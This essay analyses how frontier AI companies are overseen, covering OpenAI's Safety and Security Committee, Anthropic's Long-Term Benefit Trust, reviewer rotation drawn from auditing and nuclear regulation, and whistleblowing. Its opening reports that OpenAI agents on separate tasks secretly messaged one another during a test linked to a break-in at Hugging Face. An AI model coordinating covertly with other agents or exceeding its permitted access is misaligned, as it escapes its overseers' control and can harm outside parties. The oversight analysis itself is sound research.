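The committee's access to information is also limited. Its chair is entitled to what the company's board gets, but he has no way to find out about a problem if managers tell neither the board nor the committee. In May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were sending one another messages, but didn't understand the significance. On 27 June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models and advised that stopping the test "was not required". Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about any of this. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing its investigation.

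It is also unclear whether the committee could have stopped the test. The memorandum covers model development as well as deployment, but the strongest measure it mentions is halting a release, and OpenAI had no plans to release the main model involved. The contract that sets out the approval right might settle this, but OpenAI has not published it.

The committee's members are part-time directors. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said they deal with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

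Without staff, the committee depends on the company's own safety and security teams to analyse the evidence, so it is likely to share their mistakes. OpenAI could fix this cheaply, because the memorandum entitles the nonprofit to reasonable help from the company's employees, free of charge, and gives the nonprofit's board the final say on how much it needs. Even better, the committee could hire a few analysts who have never worked for the company.

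But the nonprofit's board is hardly separate from the company. Only two of its 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the restructuring. The report card also says that D'Angelo, who was on the committee in 2024, held a personal stake in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. A director who owns part of a supplier has a reason to want OpenAI to grow quickly, though this doesn't show that D'Angelo ever judged a model leniently.

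The two directors are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. His appointment met a condition that the nonprofit had to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board within a year. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists this condition. The OpenAI Foundation made Christiano a non-voting observer on the company's board and said its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions.

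Christiano seems likely to challenge them. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. Someone with these views is a sincere dissenter, not just a person assigned to object. But he may be more likely to make the same errors as the outside evaluators, because he founded the research organisation from which METR grew, and METR now has evaluators at OpenAI.

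### OpenAI's advisory councils

OpenAI also has bodies that can only advise. In October 2025, it announced a council on mental health. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the members' role as advising the company, asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. The members know about emotions and motivation, subjects in which OpenAI's engineers have little training, so they could correct mistakes that the staff share. But OpenAI chose the members, and the description doesn't require the company to consult them before a launch.

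OpenAI convened another group to advise on its nonprofit, and that group published its views. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight* reports that the group considered OpenAI's technology "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern. The nonprofit kept control, but OpenAI had announced this in May 2025, two months before the group reported. The recommendation therefore can't have caused the decision, though it may have made it harder to reverse.

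Much less is public about OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, addresses it alongside the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group as a body with oversight responsibility. OpenAI does not appear to have published who appoints the council, what information it receives or whether it can do more than advise. Until OpenAI does, outsiders have no reason to count the council as a check on releases.

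### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors in consultation with the company. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their main power is to elect directors.

The Trust gained a more direct role in safety in April 2026. Version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy lets it request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, and requires Anthropic to brief it regularly. The Trust could therefore ask for a review of a heavily redacted report on biological weapons, even if the policy might not otherwise require one.

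None of this lets the Trust stop an ordinary release, because it normally sees the Risk Report after the executives have decided. Unless a marginal-risk argument made the Trust's approval necessary, trustees who thought a model was too dangerous would have to persuade the executives or the directors, or replace enough directors to change the company's decision. By then the model would probably have been in use for months.

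The Trust has considerable power over the board, though. *Fortune* described Anthropic's control structure in October 2026, the month the company filed to sell shares to the public. The Trust elects a majority of the directors, and trustees may not directly own the company's stock. On almost all other matters, a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1 percent of the vote, so public shareholders will have almost no say. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

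This protects the executives who decide on releases from investors who want faster launches, but it does not guard against the executives' own mistakes. Dario Amodei, one of the founders, is one of the two people who make these decisions, in his role as chief executive. The Trust is therefore the only part of the structure that could overrule the founders on safety, and its independence from them matters more than its independence from investors.

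The Trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies and the founders' special share counts in such a vote, investors couldn't weaken the Trust against the founders' wishes, and the founders couldn't weaken it alone.

Anthropic has not said that the Trust has ever delayed a release or requested a review the company didn't want. The trustees may have had a good influence in private, or they may have had no influence.

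### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board had more power than any other body in the table, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

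Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, was one of the four. Fortune (2026) reports that he confirmed in court that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting his executives against one another. Sutskever said he later signed a letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

Helen Toner, another of the four, said in a 2024 podcast that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly tell how well those processes worked.

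Altman said he disagreed with her recollection of events. Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, replied that the law firm WilmerHale had investigated and found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, or the pace of development. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. In OpenAI's defence, it had released ChatGPT as a research preview, using a model similar to ones customers could already buy, and few people at the company expected it to become so popular.

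WilmerHale's conclusion about why the directors acted doesn't show whether Toner is right about what they knew, because a board can be badly informed about safety and still dismiss someone for another reason. OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation, so outsiders can't compare Toner's claims with the evidence.

The directors also failed because employees didn't accept their decision, a problem that better information wouldn't have fixed. The directors gave almost no explanation, so the staff couldn't assess the accusation against a leader they knew, and many expected to sell shares soon at a high price. A body with formal power still needs enough people to accept its decisions, and people accept a two-week delay much more easily than the loss of their chief executive. The committee's two formal delays were modest, but they may therefore be a better model for oversight than the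 directors' action in 2023.

### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve major releases of OpenAI's technology. In late 2022, before GPT-4's release, Microsoft tested an early version of it on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* about the test in June 2024 and said the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it found out.

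Microsoft first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. It then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. Microsoft said the board approved them later.

Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that OpenAI's own directors found out by chance, when an employee told one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting. According to Hagey, Altman had also told the directors that the joint board had approved three GPT-4 features, but when Toner asked for the documents, she found that it had approved only one.

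The test itself may have done little harm. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* covers testimony, probably about the same episode, by former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell. She didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

Campbell's point is sound, because approval after the fact gives a company little reason to ask in advance next time. The case also shows a practical weakness of approval rules, since the joint board could refuse approval but Microsoft had the model and could run it anyway. Banks solve a similar problem by requiring two people to authorise a large payment before the system will send it. A company could likewise set up its servers so that they cannot offer a new model to the public until the oversight body has entered its approval.

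### Two ethics boards that fell apart

Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. It had eight outside members, who were to meet four times that year and advise on matters such as face recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting. The company said the council couldn't function as it had wanted, and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

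People often cite the council to argue that corporate ethics boards are for show, but it ended too soon to be good evidence for that. It does show how easily a company can end a body that exists only because the company wants it. The council ended before it ever met, and a body required by a contract or a law would have lasted at least until its first meeting.

In 2019 the AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, advised the company against putting face recognition on body cameras, because the technology was unreliable and worked less well for some groups of people. The board had no power to compel Axon, but the company agreed not to sell the technology, giving up a product that police forces might have bought.

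Three years later, the board voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones carrying Tasers. Soon afterwards, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June 2022, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to put such drones in schools. The board had not considered that use, and its members had urged Axon not to make the announcement. Within four days, Axon had paused the project and nine board members had resigned.

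Smith said the drones were only an idea, far from being a product, and that he had wanted to start a public discussion. He regretted that some members had withdrawn before the company could address their technical questions. His answer is partly right, since nobody had built a drone for schools and there was still time for advice. But the company had asked for the board's opinion on a more limited version and then announced a more ambitious one.

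The members' private vote did not stop the announcement. Their public objection probably helped to stop the project, though Axon was also facing criticism from many others. But the members who resigned could no longer see the company's plans. A company can also stop following a board's advice over time. In December 2025, Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada. Axon called this early field research, not a product launch, but its old board had advised against this use.

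### NASA's safety panel

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1968, after a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test for the Apollo programme. The panel's outside experts study NASA's programmes and advise the agency's administrator, who can reject their advice.

In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had just stepped down as chair of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, told Congress that he had never been as worried about the safety of the space shuttle. He thought NASA was putting off repairs and upgrades to save money, and that nobody would know for certain when the margin of safety had become too small. Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Days later the *New York Times* reported that NASA had earlier removed five of the panel's nine members and two of its consultants. Some of them believed the agency wanted to silence them. NASA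 said it had changed the panel's charter to bring in new people.

The accident investigators criticised the panel in August 2003, and all nine members resigned in September. The panel lacked power, but it had also missed the specific danger that led to the disaster. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged Columbia's wing, and the panel's warnings were mostly about budgets, ageing equipment and staff. An administrator who took every warning seriously might have spent more on upgrades and still have launched Columbia with the same foam.

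Congress kept the panel, and a 2005 law made it harder to ignore by requiring it to report every year to Congress as well as to NASA. The panel still couldn't stop a launch. In December 2019 a software error kept Boeing's Starliner capsule from reaching the International Space Station on an uncrewed test flight. At a public meeting the following February, the panel revealed that during the flight engineers had found a second error that could have made two parts of the spacecraft collide. NASA and Boeing held a press conference about it the next day, and Boeing later agreed to repeat the flight at its own expense. NASA already knew about the error and might have demanded all this anyway, but publicity made it harder to treat the flight as a near-success.

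### How often the FDA departs from its advisers

The best data on the effects of expert advice comes from the outside committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA chooses the members and screens them for conflicts of interest. They read the manufacturer's data and the agency's own analysis, question the manufacturer and the agency at a meeting that is usually public, and vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The agency can reject the committee's vote. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it has to consult a committee or explain why it didn't.

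In a 2019 paper in the *Milbank Quarterly*, Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross compared the votes of FDA advisory committees from 2008 to 2015 with the agency's decisions. The FDA departed from 22 percent of the committees' recommendations, and in about three quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. Daval and colleagues found in a 2023 study in *JAMA Health Forum* that the agency's actions matched 88 percent of the votes from 2010 to 2021. Among drugs seeking their first approval, the FDA approved 97 percent of those the committees had supported and turned down 67 percent of those they had opposed.

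The two studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers, probably because the later study followed drugs for longer. If the FDA refuses a drug that its committee supported, then approves it two years later after another trial, the FDA looks strict at first, but the final count shows no disagreement. A drug that the committee opposed can also be approved later on better evidence, which would make the FDA look lenient.

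An agreement rate of 78 or 88 percent also overstates the committees' influence, because the FDA and its advisers look at the same data and would often agree without talking to each other. But the FDA tends to consult committees about difficult drugs, on which independent judges would disagree more often than usual. The studies can't separate these effects. They do show that the agency doesn't routinely ignore its advisers, and that a negative vote falls well short of a veto.

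The best-known case of the FDA going against a committee's advice is the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. In November 2020, ten of the 11 committee members voted that the main trial in its favour was not adequate evidence that it worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021, and three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the 2023 study. The agency responded that the drug clearly reduced a protein that builds up in patients' brains and that this reduction was reasonably likely to help them, an argument it had not asked the committee to vote on.

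The FDA went against the committee's advice, but the committee's vote and reasoning were public, and many doctors found its reasoning more convincing than the FDA's. Medicare, the government insurer that covers most older Americans, decided in 2022 to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials. Few patients took it, and its maker discontinued it in 2024.

### When advice is enough

Advisory boards can influence decisions even without the power to block them. Axon kept face recognition off its cameras for years because of a board it could have ignored, and the FDA usually follows its committees' advice. Boards with formal power have a poor record when they lack information or support. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive but couldn't prevent his return, and the company's joint board with Microsoft could not approve or refuse a test it hadn't heard about.

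Private advice is much weaker. Axon's managers announced Taser drones even though they knew about the vote against them, and people generally give others' opinions too little weight. The advice that changed decisions was mostly public, and somebody outside the organisation could act on it. An insurer could refuse to pay for aducanumab, and Congress could question NASA. An AI company's customers and regulators could act on advice too, but only if they learn what the company's advisers think.

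Even public advice is a poor defence against irreversible harm. Medicare had months to respond to the approval of aducanumab, and each patient who avoided the drug benefited. Nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model after its release, so a body most needs the power to refuse approval for open-weight releases. OpenAI's committee formally has that power. A public warning before launch might be enough for a chatbot that the company can change or withdraw in an hour.

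Companies will object that their evidence is too sensitive to discuss in public. FDA committees face a similar difficulty with drug makers' trade secrets, which the agency removes from the documents it publishes. An AI oversight body could go further and keep all the evidence private, but still publish the question it considered, the number of votes on each side and whether the company followed its advice. If OpenAI's committee had published this information, people would have learned of its two delays when they happened instead of from a lawsuit.

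## Rotation of senior reviewers

Rotation means replacing a reviewer after a fixed term, because a reviewer who starts out independent may not stay that way. Suppose she has approved five of a company's models and is now reviewing a sixth that was built with the same method. If she finds a flaw in that method, she has to admit that she missed it five times. By then she may well also like the people whose work she judges.

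Under rotation, everyone knows in advance when a reviewer's term will end, and the date doesn't depend on what the reviewer finds. Other staff changes are less predictable, because people resign for better jobs and companies reorganise teams, and managers can dismiss someone for being too strict. A reviewer who fears dismissal or hopes for another term has a reason to be lenient. A fixed term that the company can't cut short or renew removes that reason.

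### The argument for rotation

The argument for rotation rests on the assumptions that familiarity grows over time and weakens scrutiny, that a newcomer looks at the evidence afresh, and that a reviewer who expects a successor takes more care.

Reviewers usually become more familiar with a team over time, but they may know it from the start, and familiarity can grow very fast. Many people who could review a frontier company's work already know its safety team. A New York Fed employee saw bank supervisors begin siding with the banks within three weeks, and limiting reviewers to terms of several years would not fix that problem.

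Familiarity does not clearly weaken scrutiny. A reviewer who has worked with a team for years knows whose estimates tend to be optimistic and which monitor has broken before. She may also find it easier to raise an awkward point with people who trust her. Familiarity is probably most harmful when the evidence is ambiguous, because she can then give her friends the benefit of the doubt without ignoring clear evidence.

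A newcomer can help a lot if a company's methods have a lasting flaw. Suppose each new reviewer has a 50 percent chance of spotting the flaw, but anyone who misses it at first goes on missing it. If one reviewer stays for six years, there is a 50 percent chance that nobody notices the flaw. If three reviewers serve in succession over those six years, the chance falls to 12.5 percent, as long as their errors are unrelated. If all three learned to trust the same tests, the chance could still be close to 50 percent.

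The main objection to rotation is that a new reviewer knows less, so she relies more on what the staff tell her and is less able to judge it. In a 2004 study of American companies, Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found that fraudulent financial reporting was more likely in an audit firm's first three years with a client than later, and found no sign that it became more likely after a long relationship. An auditor who doesn't yet know the business is easier to fool, though companies planning a fraud may also look for a new auditor, which could explain part of the result.

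Short terms make the loss of knowledge a bigger problem. A reviewer who needs three months to learn how a company works spends an eighth of a two-year term learning, compared with a twentieth of a five-year term. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so a reviewer with a two-year term would see between four and eight reports and would still be learning during at least the first.

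Expecting a successor makes a reviewer more careful only if the successor will look at old decisions and is willing to criticise them. Otherwise a departing reviewer can leave the hard problems to the next person. She may also start looking for a job at the company she reviews. Because more reviewers leave under rotation, a cooling-off period becomes more important.

### Audit partners

Financial auditing provides the best evidence, because many countries make rotation compulsory. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limits the partner who leads the audit of a listed company, and the partner who reviews the lead partner's work, to five consecutive years with that client. Both must then stay away from the client for five years, but their firm can keep the client indefinitely.

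The European Union also makes listed companies, banks and insurers change audit firms, normally after ten years at most, and the old firm can't return for four years. Member states may allow 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The partners leading the audit must rotate after seven years and stay away for three. In 2011 the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, considered a similar rule on changing firms, but it dropped the idea after strong opposition from companies and Congress.

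The AI equivalent of rotating audit partners would be METR sending different people to review Anthropic's next report. The equivalent of rotating audit firms would be Anthropic having to use an organisation other than METR. Changing organisations would do more to counter shared methods and beliefs, but it would lose more knowledge. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s, and Mara Cameran and colleagues found in 2015 that audits there were worse in the first three years after a change than in later years.

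The strongest evidence for rotating partners comes from China, which also has a five-year limit. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses unusual data that show when auditors made a company change its draft accounts. These changes, called audit adjustments, are a direct sign that the auditor found something wrong.

Auditors made adjustments in 77 percent of cases when a partner was in the final year before compulsory rotation, 75 percent when a new partner was in the first year, and 66 percent in years not affected by rotation, according to a summary by ACCA (2018), an international accountancy body. Nearly twice as many adjustments lowered profits as raised them, and those that lowered profits did so by 16.2 percent on average. More adjustments could also mean that companies had drafted worse accounts, but it is hard to see why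 they would do so just when a partner was about to change.

The increase in the final year can't come from a fresh look, because the departing partner had known the client for years. The main difference was that someone else would soon see the work. Partners had probably been letting through some errors they could have caught earlier. If so, much of the benefit of rotation comes from the reviewer who is leaving.

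American data are much less favourable to rotation. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used confidential data from the audit regulator for 2008 to 2014. The data covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 compulsory changes of partner, according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, audit quality didn't decline over a partner's term, and there was little sign that new partners improved it.

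Rotation also took effort. After a new partner arrived, audit hours rose and fees fell, and both trends reversed later in the partner's term. Firms prepared through "shadowing", in which the next partner follows the work before taking over. The transition was more disruptive when several members of the audit team were new to the client at once.

Term limits may still be useful despite these findings. Every partner in the American data expected to leave after five years, so Gipper and colleagues could not observe what happens to a partner who stays for 15 years. Expecting a successor might also have kept partners careful throughout their terms.

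Differences between the two countries could explain the rest of the disagreement. American partners face inspections and lawsuits that may keep them strict even with clients they like, while Zhang told ACCA that personal relationships are particularly important in Chinese business and that a long one might lead to collusion. Another Chinese study, *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014), supports this explanation. It followed 273 listed companies and found that audits improved in the three years after a compulsory change of partner. They improved most in provinces with weak legal development and many competing audit firms, and did not improve where the law was more developed or a few large firms dominated.

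Frontier AI has features of both settings. Outside reviewers face little legal pressure and have close personal ties to the companies, which suggests rotation would help. But only a handful of organisations do these reviews, so it might not.

### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants but has long limited each inspector's stay. Like embedded evaluators, these inspectors see the same staff every day. They typically live near the plant, and according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022), the agency discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose earlier relationships.

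The limit has been hard to maintain. The NRC's commissioners asked the agency's staff how to balance objectivity against continuity of expertise. In a 1997 paper, the staff reported that resident inspectors had become less experienced on average and that more had left the programme in each of the past four years. In 2025, the commissioners raised the limit from seven years to ten, citing difficulty in filling the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Hanson (2025) explains in *Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042* that the old limit forced inspectors to move house at least every seven years.

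The commissioners may have been right, since a vacant post provides no protection. But they asked staff to assess later how the change had affected recruitment and retention, not objectivity, so the agency might not notice if ten years turns out to be too long.

The NRC had already weakened the old limit in 2024, when it let senior managers send an inspector back to the same plant for another term, even without a different assignment in between, while a separate manual kept the seven-year maximum. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) looked into a complaint about an inspector who finished a term at one plant, spent several years as an engineer on matters involving its operator, and then became the inspector at a neighbouring plant run by the same company. It found that the assignment broke no rule but that the agency's guidance was inconsistent, which could make its oversight look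 less trustworthy. A term limit does little unless reviewers must also spend a set period away before returning.

The NRC also takes smaller steps between rotations. Under its inspection manual, which the NRC (2026) revised in June, each resident inspector is to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, and an outgoing inspector normally has about three months to hand over to the new one. The week elsewhere is a sensible way to stop one plant's habits from seeming normal, but even small steps need enforcing. In its review of 2025 performance, the NRC rated its metric for inspectors' objectivity through diverse experience red, one of only three red ratings among 17 metrics.

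The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, usually replaces the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years. There is little direct evidence on how much this helps, but there is evidence from a related arrangement, in which federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks with state charters. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in 2014 that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Alternating between organisations therefore brought in a different standard, which replacing one state examiner with another might not have done.

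A handover to new reviewers can expose problems but also slow the review, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. When the bank outgrew its supervisory category in 2021, the Federal Reserve assigned it to a new, larger team. According to the Fed's review of the bank's failure, the new team found serious weaknesses in a bank that earlier examiners had rated satisfactory. But the team didn't issue its first full set of ratings until August 2022, and the bank failed seven months later.

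### Terms at AI companies

Anthropic's policy sets no fixed term for the Responsible Scaling Officer, who can also propose changes to the policy. The policy also does not limit how long an external reviewer can keep reviewing Risk Reports, so METR has been free to review one Anthropic report after another.

The one-year terms on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group come closer to rotation. In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI described these terms as yearly rotation but allowed its leadership to reappoint members for continuity. A one-year term that leadership can renew gives little protection, because a member who wants to stay has to please the people she advises in order to be reappointed each year. The group also approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how its AI could cause severe harm, so members who stay for years can shape what the company thinks to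 test for.

A five-year limit like the accountants' would have changed nothing so far, because Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and nobody has yet held a post under it for five years. In a field that changes this fast, a limit would need to be closer to two years to have much effect.

In 2024 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replaced its chief technology officer, Sam McCandlish, as Responsible Scaling Officer, according to AI Productivity. Both are co-founders, so Kaplan had much the same financial interest in the company as McCandlish, and probably many of the same beliefs. Kaplan may still have noticed things that McCandlish had missed, but nothing suggests that Anthropic made the change for that purpose.

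OpenAI's safety leadership has changed more often. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team on controlling future superhuman AI, left, and the company dissolved the team. Aleksander Madry, the first head of preparedness, moved to other research that July. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role by the spring of 2025, and in December OpenAI was advertising for a new head. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. With a planned rotation, OpenAI would have had a successor ready before each head left.

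OpenAI denies the August 2026 report that it disbanded the preparedness team. But *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI doesn't dispute that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity. Constantin's original article argued that "no single team now holds the whole picture". OpenAI replied that these staff all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

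Under either description, this was a reorganisation, not a rotation. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so much of the work probably stayed with people who already knew it, and few people were new to it. The reorganisation could also make it harder to notice a danger that falls between two subjects, unless Jain or someone else has time to look for it.

In their earlier working paper, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), Gipper and colleagues found that changing partners early, or changing audit firms, was more disruptive than scheduled rotation and more likely to affect quality. Early changes often happen because something has already gone wrong, so the lack of planning may not fully explain the difference. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat frequent departures from a safety team as a substitute for rotation.

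### Staffing a rotating panel

Suppose a company wants a panel of four reviewers who each serve for two years and then stay away for four. Four people serve in years one and two, another four in years three and four, and another four in years five and six. The original four can return in year seven, so the company needs 12 qualified people. In general, the number is

seats × (term + gap) / term

which here is 4 × (2 + 4) / 2 = 12.

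| Arrangement, with two-year terms | Qualified people needed |
|---|---|
| Four permanent reviewers | 4 |
| Only the lead reviewer rotates, with a four-year gap | 6 |
| All four rotate, with a two-year gap | 8 |
| All four rotate, with a four-year gap | 12 |
| Three companies, each with its own pool and a four-year gap | 36 |
| Three companies sharing one pool, with a four-year gap | 12 |

Twelve suitable people may be hard to find, even though a few hundred work on evaluating frontier AI. If each seat needs a different specialist, the company has to find three people for each specialism, and there may not be three who understand, say, how to detect hidden goals in a model and are also free of ties to the company. Twelve also includes no spares to cover illness, resignations or conflicts of interest.

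Staggering the terms makes rotation less disruptive. If two members of a four-member panel leave each year, the panel always has two people with at least a year's experience. This fits the American finding that audits suffer more disruption when several team members are new. But the experienced members may pass on their mistaken assumptions, so newcomers should write their own first assessment before the handover begins.

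Rotating only the lead reviewer halves the number of people needed and resembles the American rule for auditors. It makes most sense if the lead makes the important judgments, and will achieve little if the lead mainly signs work done by the permanent members.

Sharing a pool of reviewers between companies requires the fewest people. A reviewer could spend two years at Anthropic, two at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind before returning to Anthropic, so 12 people could fill all three panels continuously. The main problem is secrecy, since each reviewer would learn things that would be valuable to the next company. Accountants handle similar conflicts under duties of confidentiality, and METR already has evaluators at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A shared pool would also spread its members' blind spots to all three companies, so it ought to include people with different training.

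Someone other than the companies should assign reviewers to them. If a company picks each successor, it can replace one lenient reviewer with another. Random assignment would prevent this, and it was part of the package of changes that made audits in Gujarat more honest. Each draw would have to exclude reviewers who hadn't completed their four-year gap.

Rotating the executives who make the final decision is harder to justify. Clear responsibility is the best reason for having one or two people decide, and rotation weakens it because an executive may leave the post after two years, before anyone discovers that a decision was wrong. The executives can stay in their posts while the people who check the evidence rotate.

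The Chinese results suggest one more inexpensive measure. Each new reviewer could begin by choosing one of their predecessor's judgments, re-examining the original evidence, and publishing whether it supported the conclusion. The predecessor wouldn't know in advance which judgment the successor would choose, so they would have a reason to be careful with all of them.

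## Dissent inside the company and whistleblowing

A reviewer who re-examines old evidence can use only what the company kept and is willing to show. If someone left a bad test result out of the files, the company's employees are the most likely to know. They usually see more than any outside reviewer, and see it sooner. But the company pays them, can dismiss them and can hold them to confidentiality agreements, so their usefulness as a check depends largely on how they can object and what happens to them if they do.

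### Four ways to object

Suppose an engineer thinks a safeguard is much weaker than her team believes. She can raise the concern at a team meeting, which is quick and lets colleagues correct her if she has misunderstood something. But this may leave no record, and the team can overrule her without anyone outside the team knowing.

A dissenting team member can make a formal internal report to a compliance officer, an executive or a director, so that someone outside the team has to deal with it. She can go to a regulator, which may be able to demand documents and punish the company. Or she can tell the public, under her own name or through a journalist. Going public reaches the most people but usually gives her the least legal protection, and she might reveal something that should have stayed secret.

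Most whistleblowers seem to raise their concerns internally first. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites data on people who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, for reporting violations. Three quarters of them had first tried to get the problem fixed within their organisation.

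Some employees resign and then speak out. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 and complained that its safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026). Jacob Coxon left in September and warned that AI companies "are gambling with our lives", as Hajdari (2026) reports in *A gamble with our lives*. Both men knew the company well, so their warnings deserve attention, but outsiders can verify little in such general statements. A claim that the company had skipped a particular test would be much easier to check.

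### What only insiders can see

Other checks can fail without the people running them noticing, so METR wanted Anthropic's employees to read the company's checklist answers in the 2025 pilot. OpenAI's directors learned of the unapproved GPT-4 test in India from an employee, not from the joint safety board.

Anthropic's policy similarly relies on employees to prevent excessive redaction. Anthropic notes that employees who receive the unredacted Risk Report can raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. Outsiders would need to see both versions to do the same.

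Insiders are a weaker safeguard when very few of them know about a problem. If five people know about a failed test, an anonymous report leaves managers with only five suspects. Each of the five may also wait for one of the others to report it.

### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber O-rings meant to seal it had stiffened in the cold. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against going ahead.

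Roger Boisjoly, one of these engineers, had warned his managers in a memo six months earlier that a failed joint could kill the crew. Thiokol set up a team to work on the seals, but it was short of people and money. When the forecast for the launch site fell well below freezing, Thiokol's engineers held a telephone conference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. The engineers pointed out that the coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), also had the worst leak of hot gas past the rings. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below that temperature.

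Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, replied that the evidence was inconclusive because gas had also leaked on a warm day. He asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Another NASA manager, George Hardy, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers voted to recommend the launch, and the engineers had no vote.

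When the conference resumed, a Thiokol manager read out the new recommendation. NASA asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed and faxed it. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval for the launch never heard about the objection.

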